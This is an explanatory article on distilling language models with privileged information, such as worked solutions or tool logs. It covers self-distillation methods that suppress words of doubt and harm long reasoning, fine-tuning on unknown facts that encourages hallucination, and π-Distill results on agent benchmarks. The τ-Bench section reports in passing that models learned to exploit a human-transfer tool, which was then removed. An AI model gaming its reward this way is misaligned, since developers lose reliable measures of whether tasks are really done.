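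GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME24 score from 54.7 to 56.0, while SDPO with the full solution lowered it by about 40% of its value. When the teacher was given only the written-up solution, the score fell less, but the student still ended below its starting point. In the same test, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 46% and Qwen3-8B's by 12%. The teacher's probabilities differed most from the student's at words expressing doubt, such as "Hmm", where the KL divergence was up to 6.8 times the average. Updating the teacher during training made the results worse, because each more confident student became the next teacher.

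One AIME24 problem shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. The task is to count the ways to fill a 2 × 3 grid with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The SDPO student correctly worked out that the top row's digits add up to 8 and each column's digits add up to 9. It then counted ten possibilities for each column and answered 1,000, ignoring the condition on the top row. Trying a top row of 000 would have exposed the mistake, since the columns would then add up to only 27. The GRPO student, which repeatedly checked its work, found the correct answer, 45.

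Kim and colleagues tested whether the loss of doubt causes the lower scores by suppressing words of doubt without showing the model any solution. GRPO assigns each token a value that determines whether training makes that token more or less likely. They capped this value at −0.5 for the ten words of doubt, so training discouraged those words even in correct solutions. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under SDPO.

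This is good evidence that suppressing such words can harm reasoning, but not that it is the only way a visible solution causes harm. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because their list misses many expressions of doubt. Another possible reason is that SDPO also teaches other habits, such as the early answers that Lee and colleagues observed. The penalty may also remove more than doubt, since "check" is on the list and often introduces an actual check.

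### Why narrow tasks gain

Earlier experiments with SDPO had produced the opposite result. In chemistry and other sciences, tool use and programming, students trained with SDPO became more accurate than those trained with GRPO and wrote much shorter answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The 2,400 chemistry questions belong to only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. The programming experiments used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested on different ones.

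They checked this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and cut the answers to as little as an eighth of their length. With 512, its training scores fell behind GRPO's. On unseen problems from AIME24 and MATH500, GRPO's scores improved as the number of training problems grew. SDPO lowered scores most when there were few training problems, and even with the full set the student scored below the original model. On the easier AMC23, however, SDPO with the full set raised the score from 0.67 to 0.73.

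A student that keeps seeing the same kinds of problem can learn the method for each kind, and then it has little need to search or express doubt. The gains in chemistry are real for familiar kinds of problem, but they do not show that the student can still reason about unfamiliar ones. In the mathematics experiment, high scores on a few training problems came with worse results on other problems. Lee and colleagues also found a loss in programming, although all their training solutions had passed their tests.

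### Writers who know more than the model

A human writer who has not seen an answer key can cause a similar problem by knowing facts that the model does not. Leo Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that a model which imitates such a writer will learn to make facts up. As in the spreadsheet example, the model guesses what the writer knew, continues as if it were sure, and asks too few questions. Gao thinks the worst feature of this failure is that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed. The same argument applies to skills, so a model that imitates a person who is good at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely.

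According to The Decoder, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, similarly predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate (state false things as fact) more often. He recommended training data that includes expressions of uncertainty, followed by reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use them.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. One unknown fact was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of known and unknown facts.

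The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped early, they did almost no harm, because the model had not yet memorised most of them. As it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell in proportion:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

When half the facts in the training data were unknown to the model, it answered 43.0% of test questions correctly if training stopped early and 38.8% if training continued until it had memorised everything. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

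Gekhman and colleagues thought their results supported Gao's and Schulman's explanation, partly because accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour another explanation, that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. They reproduced the effect in newer models, with a drop of about 15 percentage points on known facts, and then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were just learning to guess, both kinds should lower accuracy on known facts equally. But 10,000 realistic names lowered it by 10.3 points, and 10,000 codes by only 2.1. With a million new facts, the losses were 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes.

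This is strong evidence that interference causes the forgetting. It does not refute Gao's argument, which concerns questions whose answers the model never learned, because Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. They reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This remedy may not reduce guessing, because there is no reason to expect that the earlier copy guessed less.

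Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested both known and unknown subjects, using answers that volunteers had written for a chatbot. They split each answer into separate claims, asked the base model several questions about each claim and removed those it could not consistently recall. If too little remained, a refusal replaced the answer. They then varied the proportion of known claims in the training text and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people:

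| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, so the difference in behaviour must come from the answers. When the answers contained only claims the model knew, it could learn to answer if it knew the facts and refuse if it did not. When the model did not know half the claims, the training text contradicted that rule, and the model almost stopped refusing. This supports Gao's explanation more directly than the experiments on forgetting do.

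The improvement has a drawback, since the most cautious model also gave the fewest correct facts. *FLAME* (2024) proposed keeping out facts the model does not know by letting it write its own training answers, which takes fewer resources. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, this method did not reduce false claims, because the base model's own answers already contained many.

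## Language models that grade their own attempts with the solution in view

When a teacher writes the training text with the answer in view, the student learns from reasoning it would not have produced itself. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempts. The same model, with the solution in its prompt, supplies only the target probabilities.

### How a training step works

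Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the version called OPSD, which uses a worked solution r to a problem x:

1. The student receives x and writes an attempt y of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives x, r and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way after understanding the solution. It does not write anything. The training program places the student's attempt after the prompt, as if the teacher had written it.
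3. At each position n, the teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, based on x, r and the student's text so far, y_{<n}. The student does the same without r.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the forward KL divergence, averaged over the |y| tokens of the attempt:

L = (1/|y|) Σ_n KL( p_T(·|x, r, y_{<n}) ‖ p_S(·|x, y_{<n}) )

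This loss provides a target for each of about 150,000 vocabulary entries at every position, whereas reinforcement learning provides one reward for a whole attempt. The loss does not depend on whether the attempt is correct, so the student can also learn from its failures. The teacher keeps the weights the model had before training, which Zhao and colleagues found more stable than updating them.

The choice of divergence made a large difference. After 50 training steps, forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the AIME25 competition problems from 36.7 to 43.9. Reverse KL reached only 37.5, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, reached 36.9.

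Seeing the solution changes the model's style as well as its mathematics, so another adjustment was necessary. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's predictions differed most on words such as "wait", "think" and "therefore", which dominated the loss. So they capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss at each position. Without the cap, the small model's score collapsed during training.

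A cheaper variant compares only the probabilities of the token that the student actually wrote. It uses the difference

A_n = log p_T(y_n | x, r, y_{<n}) − log p_S(y_n | x, y_{<n})

as a reward for that token. Comparing the whole vocabulary uses more memory but worked somewhat better. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 84.1% of AIME25 after training with the full comparison and 82.1% after training with the cheaper one.

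### Solutions, feedback and demonstrations

Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, which is called thinking mode. In OPSD, the student writes its attempts with thinking mode off, while the teacher has it on. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models with thinking mode on. The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems, AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25. "Best" means the highest score during training.

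| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The best scores are somewhat inflated, since the highest of several test results is partly due to luck. At step 100, only the smallest model had improved by much. The comparison with GRPO also favours OPSD, because the training problems did not suit GRPO. Soon, in more than half of GRPO's batches, all the attempts at a problem scored the same, so it had nothing to reinforce.

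OPSD's main advantage is that it needs less generated text than GRPO. It used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. However, each OPSD step takes more computation for the same amount of text. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

Two related methods give the teacher other information. In SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues (2026), the student writes a program and the teacher sees the error messages or test results from running it. (The experiments by Kim and colleagues described earlier used SDPO's training procedure but gave the teacher a solution.) According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, SDPO solved 48.8% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO can also keep training a model on a single hard problem until it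 finds a solution. This took a third as many attempts as sampling from an unchanged model to reach the same chance of success.

SDFT, by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), aims to teach a model new skills without making it forget old ones. The teacher sees a demonstration of the task, and the model learns from its own version of that demonstration. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on somebody else's text, which can change its weights a great deal. SDFT changes them less, and Shenfeld and colleagues reported that the model also forgot less.

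It is unclear whether self-distillation causes more or less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO damaged earlier abilities less than GRPO did. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which trained models on a series of tasks instead of one, found that self-distillation caused more forgetting and sometimes a collapse in performance.

### What the signal rewards

At the start of training, teacher and student have the same weights, and in the simplest case their prompts are identical except that the teacher's includes the solution. The reward A_n is then the log ratio of a token's probability with and without the solution, the score introduced earlier.

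Suppose a student can next either state a result or stop to check its work. The probabilities below are invented. The last column shows how strongly the full-vocabulary loss, without the cap, pushes each option up or down. This push is proportional to p_T − p_S.

| Next token | Without solution | With solution | Log ratio | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" | 0.20 | 0.02 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | −0.18 |
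| A token of the known answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | ln 1.8 = +0.59 | +0.40 |
| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.08 | ln 0.27 = −1.32 | −0.22 |

The student's penalty for writing "wait" is about four times its reward for writing the answer. The teacher has no reason to write "wait", since the solution it is given shows that the answer is right. Without the solution, the student's best guess may be wrong at half of such points.

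The two changes also carry over to new problems differently. The answer token differs between problems, so making it more likely in one does not reveal the answer to the next. But "wait" is the same token in every problem, and a student can easily learn to write it less often. If an attempt has ten points like this one and the student fully matches the teacher, the student's chance of writing "wait" at least once falls from 89% to 18%.

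In examples from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), a teacher with information about the answer discouraged words of self-correction, even in an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. In principle, such a teacher could encourage "wait" after a mistake, because it can see that the attempt has gone wrong. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. When the student wrote "But wait" in the failed attempt, the log ratios of teacher to student probability for the two words were −1.96 and −4.97. In a successful attempt, the word "but" at a moment of self-correction had a log ratio of −12.70, which means the informed teacher gave it a probability over 300,000 times lower than the student did. The same teacher without the answer favoured such words. These few selected passages illustrate the effect but do not show how common it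 is.

### Losses in models that reason at length

Kaur and colleagues tested OPSD on five models in thinking mode. They trained the models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with attempts of up to 4,096 tokens and thinking mode on for both student and teacher. They then tested the models on the 90 problems of AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 38,912 tokens per attempt. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts.

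| Model | Before training | After (mean of three runs) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 31.3 | −8.4 to −3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.6 | −8.1 to −3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −8.4 to −3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.1 | −6.4 to −1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 59.8 | −3.1 to +0.2 |

All 15 training runs ended with scores below the original model's. In the main runs, the smallest model had the largest average drop, from 37.2 to 30.8, a relative loss of 17%.

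Training on short attempts could explain this loss, since a model trained on attempts of at most 4,096 tokens might become worse at using 38,912. To check, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own attempts with the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher, using the same limit of 4,096 tokens. The student's score rose from 37.2 to 39.2 when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0 when the teacher was also given the solution. The rise is just within the margin of error, but the difference between the two students is not (its 95% interval is 1.9 to 6.5 points). Giving the teacher the solution therefore caused harm that short attempts cannot explain.

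The harm appears only when the models are allowed long answers. When Kaur and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better, because their shorter answers more often finished within the limit. With limits of 32,768 tokens or more, they did no better than the originals, and sometimes worse. Averaged over the five models, OPSD shortened answers from 19,395 tokens to 15,391. A developer who tested only with short limits would conclude that the training had worked.

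The teacher, which is the original model with the solution in its prompt, wrote much shorter answers and still solved at least as many problems. The student learned to write shorter answers but did not become as accurate as the teacher, whose accuracy depended on having the solution.

### Fewer points at which the reasoning can branch

Kaur and colleagues examined how the solution changes the teacher's predictions by looking for points in an attempt where the model could plausibly continue in several ways. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 0.25, and as a lock if that probability was above 0.65. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, forks made up a median of 8.3% of positions without privileged information and 3.5% with a full solution. Locks rose from about 69% to 77%. Giving the teacher only the final answer had a smaller effect.

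Both rates stayed almost the same for a version of the model trained to answer without long reasoning, which may explain why such models benefit from OPSD more reliably. The measurements with the full solution covered at most the first 1,536 tokens of each attempt, compared with 3,072 in the other conditions, so they may overstate the difference.

The trained students also wrote fewer words of doubt and self-correction, but the change was modest. Per 1,000 tokens, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35, words for backtracking from 6.45 to 6.29 and words for hedging from 3.79 to 3.62. The total number of these words fell mostly because the answers were shorter. The effect was larger with the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Its student wrote "wait" 3.79 times per 1,000 tokens when the teacher had not seen the solution and 2.54 times when it had.

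Kaur and colleagues do not claim that losing forks caused the lower scores. One of their experiments suggests that obvious words, such as those expressing doubt, are only part of the explanation. Students scored 38.5 when the uninformed teacher's loss was applied only to words of doubt, and 38.6 when it was applied to an equally small random selection of tokens, so the words of doubt were no more useful for training than other tokens. A choice between two methods can also occur at an ordinary mathematical symbol.

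The results also depend on the training task. When Kaur and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 lost 1.1 points on average across Countdown and the three competitions, but OLMo-3-7B-Think gained 1.6. Two models without long reasoning each gained 0.6, which is within the margin of error.

These results also help explain why Zhao and colleagues saw gains. Their students wrote training attempts with thinking mode off, so training did not act directly on long reasoning. When Kaur and colleagues switched thinking mode off during training, Qwen3-4B's score barely changed, from 59.1 to 59.0. When they left it on, the score fell to 53.2.

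### Fewer different solutions

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Researchers detect this by comparing pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes an experiment by Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 and lowered its pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5.

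In one method, the teacher receives a correct solution sampled from the student's own attempts. Suppose the student solves a problem by algebra in 90% of its correct attempts and by geometry in 10%. The teacher then usually receives an algebraic solution and makes the student even more likely to use algebra. Geometry becomes rarer, although it is also correct and the student may need it for a problem where algebra fails.

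The self-distilled model produced fewer distinct solutions than one trained with GRPO, even though its next-token predictions had higher entropy. Checking entropy would not have revealed this loss of variety, because a model can vary its wording while always using the same method.

Kaur and colleagues' results show a weaker pattern. After OPSD, each of the five models solved one to four fewer of the 90 problems in 16 attempts, a difference too small to be conclusive for any one model. With the larger teacher, there was no detectable fall, as students solved 62 problems if the teacher had not seen the solution and 61 if it had. The informed teacher's student gave more distinct answers per problem (6.68 instead of 5.98), but more of its attempts were wrong, so accuracy can fall without a loss of variety.

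### Testing whether the correct solution matters

When OPSD improves a student, the solution may not be the reason. The teacher can also differ from the student in its instructions and in whether thinking mode is on. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separate these influences by adding p_N, the probabilities of the same teacher without the solution:

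log p_T − log p_S = (log p_T − log p_N) + (log p_N − log p_S)

The first bracket is the effect of the solution, and the second is every other difference between the teacher and the student. At the start of training with a thinking teacher, the solution accounted for 46% of the total signal in mathematics and 39% in science, measured along that signal's direction.

Shrestha and Tessier trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 mathematics problems. The students had thinking mode off during training and in the main tests. Each teacher saw the correct solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution. The table gives average scores on MATH-500, AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25.

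| Teacher | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.3 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 24.4 | 37.3 | 59.5 |
| Thinking off, solution to another problem | 34.3 | 44.5 | 67.6 |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 36.1 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Thinking on, no solution | 32.0 | 48.5 | 60.3 |

With a non-thinking teacher, the wrong solution worked better than the right one at every size. Shrestha and Tessier cite concurrent work by Ichihara and colleagues, which also found that a solution from another problem could preserve or improve performance.

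A likely reason is the teacher's prompt, which told it to explore different approaches and not to be afraid to backtrack. When given an unrelated solution, the teacher still had this instruction but no correct reasoning to follow, so it may have favoured more searching. The experiment does not test this explanation, because no teacher received the instruction without a solution.

Showing a thinking teacher the correct solution added about nine points for the 4B model and four for the 1.7B model, but nothing for the 8B model. After training on science problems, the 8B students scored within 0.3 points of each other on every test, whether or not their teacher had seen the solution. The smallest model did better on all three science tests when its teacher had not seen the solution. How much the solution helps therefore depends on the model, the subject and whether the teacher is in thinking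 mode.

For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement may be the recovery of an ability it already had. Before training, it scored 25.0 on AIME24 with thinking mode off and 74.7 with it on. A thinking teacher can bring some of this reasoning into the student's direct answers. When Shrestha and Tessier tested with thinking mode on, the average over the three competitions was 62.50 before training, 64.45 after training with the solution and 64.35 after training without it. Training with the solution therefore raised the average by 1.95 points, but the solution itself accounted for only 0.10 of them.

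With a non-thinking teacher, the changes in the students' probabilities during training resembled the effect of giving the teacher another problem's solution more closely than the effect of giving it the correct one. This was true for all three model sizes and both subjects. So a close match between the student's changes and the teacher's signal does not show that the student learned from the solution.

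Shrestha and Tessier ran each training condition only once and used only Qwen3 models, whose scores can rise even under a random training signal, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* points out. They also penalized repeated words more heavily when testing the students of non-thinking teachers than when testing the untrained model, so those students' gains over the untrained model are uncertain. The difference in penalty does not affect the comparison between right and wrong solutions. The findings do not contradict the harm that Kaur and colleagues measured, because their comparison used the same larger teacher with and without the solution.

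### Choosing what the teacher sees

If a full solution can harm the student, a developer might give the teacher less information. Under the rule from *One Symptom, Three Levers* mentioned earlier, hints should be safer than a full solution and a bare answer should be the most dangerous, but the experiments only partly support this.

Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher with only the final answer harmed its students less than one with a full solution. Students of the answer-only teacher stayed closer to the original model when they had many tokens to use, and their answers shortened less. This fits Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's reasoning became short only when it had a complete line of reasoning to follow.

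*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of information given to a larger teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that the score on C-Eval, a benchmark of exam questions, was 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information. The score fell to 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer and rose to 71.3 when it had hints that describe each step without carrying it out.

Shrestha and Tessier found nearly the reverse. They trained Qwen3-8B with a non-thinking teacher on about 4,950 problems and tested it on AIME24:

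| Information given to the teacher | AIME24 score |
|---|---|
| Short hints about the method | 31.1 |
| Worked solution from the dataset | 61.1 |
| Reasoning written by Qwen3-32B | 63.3 |
| Final answer only | 66.7 |
| Reasoning written by Qwen3-8B itself | 69.4 |

The hints were far worse than anything else. The model's own reasoning was clearly better than the dataset's solution, perhaps because it was closer to what the student would write. The difference between the final answer and the solution was within the margin of error.

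The poor result for hints may come from the prompt. Shrestha and Tessier put every kind of information under the heading "Reference Solution" and told the teacher to derive the same final answer, even though the hints contained no answer. Yu and colleagues also had a larger teacher, which can do more with a hint. The poor result therefore doesn't show that hints never work. Kaur and colleagues note that Cursor uses short hints in this way to train its coding model, Composer 2.5.

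Showing the teacher feedback on the student's own attempt may work better than showing it any general solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* summarises a comparison by Kara and Ersoy (2026), in which a separate model wrote a critique that repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students whose teacher saw this critique scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than students trained with GRPO.

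The reason seems to be that a reference solution usually takes a different route from the student's attempt. Showing the solution to the teacher changes its probabilities at every step, including the correct ones, which pushes the student to imitate a route it did not need. The critique changes them mainly where the attempt went wrong, but it requires a second model that can find the mistakes.

Another option is to give the teacher a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. Many different answers can satisfy the same rubric. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that rubrics preserved variety but improved accuracy only a little.

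### Filtering and rationing the information

Other methods keep the solution but limit its influence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes several of them.

AR-OPD uses two versions of the teacher. One sees the first half of the solution, without the answer, and the other sees everything. The student's target lies between them:

target = p_half + 0.6 × (p_full − p_half)

If the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.16 when it sees half the solution and 0.02 when it sees all of it, the target is 0.076. The student still learns to write "wait" less often than a teacher that sees half the solution, but more often than one that sees all of it. Training on these targets reduced unjustified shortcuts by more than 20%.

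Purified OPSD tries to remove the shortcut by adding a teacher that sees the answer but not the problem. This teacher cannot reason about the problem, so any preference it has for particular tokens must come from having seen the answer. The method subtracts this teacher's influence from the main teacher's signal, and the student keeps using words of doubt about as often as before.

ATESD adjusts how much of the solution it gives the teacher during training. It gives more when the student's progress stalls and less when the student is learning quickly, and it improved scores by 0.95 to 2.33 points on three sizes of Qwen3. Anti-SD is more radical, training the student to diverge from the informed teacher to encourage exploration.

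DemoPSD adjusts how closely the student follows the teacher at each token. The student follows the teacher where their probabilities are similar and ignores it where they are very different, on the assumption that a large difference comes from the privileged information. This risks ignoring useful corrections, because a large difference can also arise when the student has made a real mistake.

Yu and colleagues address this problem by showing the privileged information to both models before comparing them. Their teacher is a larger model, so it differs from the student in ability as well as in what it sees. For each token y_n in the student's attempt, they calculate

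gap = | log p_T(y_n | x, r, y_{<n}) − log p_S(y_n | x, r, y_{<n}) |

Since both models see r (here, helpful cues without the answer), a large gap should reflect a difference in ability that the student may be able to learn to close. DOPD trains the student to match the teacher closely at tokens with a large gap and applies a weaker signal elsewhere.

To test this idea, Yu and colleagues removed a fifth of the tokens from ordinary on-policy distillation. Removing those with the largest gaps cut the gain after 100 steps by about half, while removing random tokens or those with the smallest gaps made almost no difference. Without such selection, giving the cues only to the teacher improved the student at first but later made it worse, so even moderate information could harm the student. The full method scored an average of 7.5 points higher than ordinary on-policy distillation over eight benchmarks.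 However, it requires a larger teacher, which self-distillation was meant to avoid.

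## Tool-using agents trained from another model's recorded actions

An AI agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as a database lookup or a flight search. Developers often train a small agent by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's successful runs and then applying reinforcement learning. However, some companies hide their models' full reasoning and show only a summary and the actions. A small agent fine-tuned on the actions alone gets no examples of the reasoning that led to them.

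In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues put the actions in the teacher's prompt instead. In their method, π-Distill, the teacher is the small model itself. It reads a log of the actions that solved a task and attempts the task with its own reasoning, and the student learns from these attempts.

### What the teacher sees

The logs came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its reasoning is public, so Penaloza and colleagues could also measure how much hiding it reduces performance. For each training task, they used the successful run with the fewest steps. In one run, a customer wants to return a yoga mat and a dumbbell set. DeepSeek asks her to identify herself, finds her account by name and zip code, opens the order, asks her to confirm and submits the return.

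The teacher receives one of three versions of such a run:

- **Calls with arguments:** every function the stronger model used and what it entered, such as the account lookup with the customer's name and zip code.
- **Calls only:** the names of the functions.
- **Self-written hints:** a summary of two or three sentences, written by the model in training.

The student can recover much of this information, for example by asking the customer for the zip code. A teacher with the full log may skip that question because it already has the answer, but a teacher given only a list of function names has no such reason to skip it.

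### One model in both roles

Let s be the task and conversation so far, I the privileged information, o what the agent writes and R(o) its reward. The teacher π_T(o|s,I) and the student π_S(o|s) share their weights. The teacher makes the attempts, and training maximises

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student

J_teacher = E[ R(o) ] − β KL( π_T ‖ π_S )

J_student = E[ (π_S(o|s) / π_T(o|s,I)) R(o) ] − β KL( π_T ‖ π_S )

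Both averages are over the teacher's attempts. The first objective updates the teacher and holds the student's probabilities fixed, and the second does the reverse.

The teacher's objective rewards success but penalises attempts that the student would be unlikely to write. This is because the best training examples are better than the student's current work but close enough to it for the student to learn from, according to *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation*, an explainer on the first author's website.

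The ratio in the student's objective corrects for the teacher having made the attempts. π_T cancels out in the average over all attempts, leaving the reward that the student would earn on its own. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on successful runs, this lets the student learn from the teacher's failures as well as its successes.

A drawback of the correction is that the reward hardly reinforces steps the student is much less likely to take than the teacher. If the teacher takes a step with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.01, the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is about 0.011.

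The weight α determines which role training updates. At α = 1, training updates only the teacher, and the student improves because the two share parameters. At α = 0, training updates only the student, and at α = 0.5 it updates both.

The penalty β keeps the teacher and student close. A value above zero gave the best result in 17 of 21 configurations, and the penalty mattered most when the teacher was being trained. It has to compare the teacher with the current student. When Penaloza and colleagues compared the teacher with the original model instead, performance deteriorated and sometimes collapsed.

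They also tested on-policy self-distillation with a task reward, in which the student maximises its reward minus β KL( π_S ‖ π_T ).

### Training the teacher first

A more obvious approach is to train an informed teacher by reinforcement learning, then fine-tune a separate student on its successful attempts. Penaloza and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks, using hints the model wrote itself. The student did better than one fine-tuned on DeepSeek's actions alone, but worse than one fine-tuned on DeepSeek's full reasoning. They attribute the weaker result to the lack of negative examples. When they replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on both successes and failures, the student did better than the one fine-tuned on full reasoning.

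Training only the teacher, with weights shared between teacher and student, beat all of these by a wide margin. Because this version never trained the student directly, the result supports sharing weights more than training both roles at once. The two-stage approach also requires the developer to choose which version of the teacher to copy. Alternating between the two stages did not work, because teacher and student tended to become the same. The explainer suggests training the teacher first and then using on-policy self-distillation, but Penaloza and colleagues did not test this.

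### Results

In Travel Planner, the agent plans a trip within the user's constraints by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. The benchmark has 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks. In τ-Bench, the agent serves a simulated customer. Penaloza and colleagues trained on 500 retail tasks, 300 of which had logs, and tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They removed the tool for transferring a customer to a human, because models learned to exploit it.

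The tables give the percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation over three runs. "Full reasoning" means fine-tuning on DeepSeek's reasoning and actions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Travel Planner | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 ± 2.2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 6.4 ± 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 27.5 ± 1.0 | 23.9 ± 0.4 | 6.7 ± 3.1 |
| Actions only, then RL | 31.3 ± 2.8 | 23.5 ± 4.3 | 6.0 ± 2.0 |
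| Full reasoning, then RL | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 29.1 ± 2.1 | 8.0 ± 3.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 ± 1.5 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 14.0 ± 5.7 |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 31.1 ± 0.7 | 12.0 ± 6.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1 ± 7.2 | 30.6 ± 0.7 | 7.3 ± 1.2 |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1 ± 2.2 | 29.7 ± 0.3 | 9.3 ± 3.1 |

And for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Travel Planner | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
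| None | 17.6 ± 2.2 | 5.0 ± 1.9 | 2.2 ± 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 25.1 ± 3.8 | 15.2 ± 0.2 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| Actions only, then RL | 23.3 ± 1.3 | 17.6 ± 2.7 | 5.3 ± 2.3 |
| Full reasoning, then RL | 26.4 ± 1.2 | 23.3 ± 3.0 | 6.7 ± 5.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 29.8 ± 1.1 | 23.1 ± 0.0 | 10.6 ± 6.6 |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 28.5 ± 4.4 | 25.3 ± 0.6 | 8.0 ± 5.3 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 33.8 ± 6.9 | 22.6 ± 0.9 | 6.0 ± 2.0 |
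| π-Distill, α = 1 | 28.2 ± 6.3 | 22.5 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 5.3 |

The strongest result is the larger model's on Travel Planner, where it scores 13 to 17 points higher than with plain reinforcement learning and 8 to 12 points higher than with training on full reasoning. At α = 1, it comes close to DeepSeek itself, which scored 45.0%.

On the retail tasks, π-Distill clearly beats plain reinforcement learning, but its lead over full reasoning is at most two points, which is within the variation between runs. For the smaller model, two of the three versions score slightly below full reasoning. DeepSeek scored 51.3%, so much of its ability did not transfer. The airline results are too noisy to rank the methods because one task is worth two points.

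The scores are somewhat inflated because each run's score comes from the period when it did best on the test tasks. π-Distill also benefits because the tables show its best configurations, chosen from among different forms of privileged information.

A third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, failed every task even with the log in its prompt, so Penaloza and colleagues first had to fine-tune it on full reasoning. The best version of π-Distill then beat reinforcement learning by 1.7 points on Travel Planner and 2.3 on retail.

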